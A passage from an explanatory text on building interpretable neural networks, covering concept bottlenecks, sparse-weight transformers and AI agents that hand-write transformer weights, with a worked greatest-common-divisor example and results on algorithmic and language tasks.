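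A concept bottleneck makes a network first predict concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then identify the species from those concepts alone. Anyone can correct a wrong concept and see whether the answer changes. In the 2020 study by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues that popularised the design, adding the bottleneck raised the error rate on bird photographs from about 18% to 20%, or to 24% when the two stages were trained separately. It did not increase error on knee X-rays. The design needs a list of concepts in advance, and nobody has a list that covers everything people write about.

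In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with sparse weights, meaning that nearly all the weights were fixed at zero and each unit had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error. But the sparse models took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, which rules the method out for the largest models.

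A transformer can also be built without training. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write every weight of small transformers in code. The agents tried a design, got its score and revised it, typically about 40 times. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, reached 100% accuracy on new examples.

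One of these networks finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It repeatedly replaces A and B with their difference and the smaller of the two:

(12, 18) → (6, 12) → (6, 6) → (0, 6) → (6, 0)

The result is 6. Each step needs only three ReLU units, since |A − B| = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A), and the smaller number is A − ReLU(A − B). The network loses a lot of information, because every pair of numbers whose greatest common divisor is 6 ends at (6, 0), but the rule in the previous paragraph still explains the network completely.

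Mehta and colleagues tested whether such models are understandable by having Opus 5.5 describe each one in at most 200 words. A fresh session then had to rebuild the model from the description alone. All the rebuilt algorithmic models were again 100% accurate, with 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals on average. Without a description, the rebuilt models were about 2,000 times as large as the originals, so the descriptions did convey how the originals worked. (No people took part in this test, so it shows only that the descriptions were clear to another AI system.)

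Language was much harder, which gives Cheng's thesis some support. The agents' models clearly beat a trivial baseline on three of four tasks, but on recognising paraphrases they did worse than always giving the most common answer. The best model for judging whether a film review is positive contains 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule that reverses praise after a word like "not". When agents rebuilt the language models from 200-word descriptions, accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points on average. But the correlation between the rebuilt models' predictions and the originals' was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for models rebuilt without a description, so the descriptions captured only part of what these models do.
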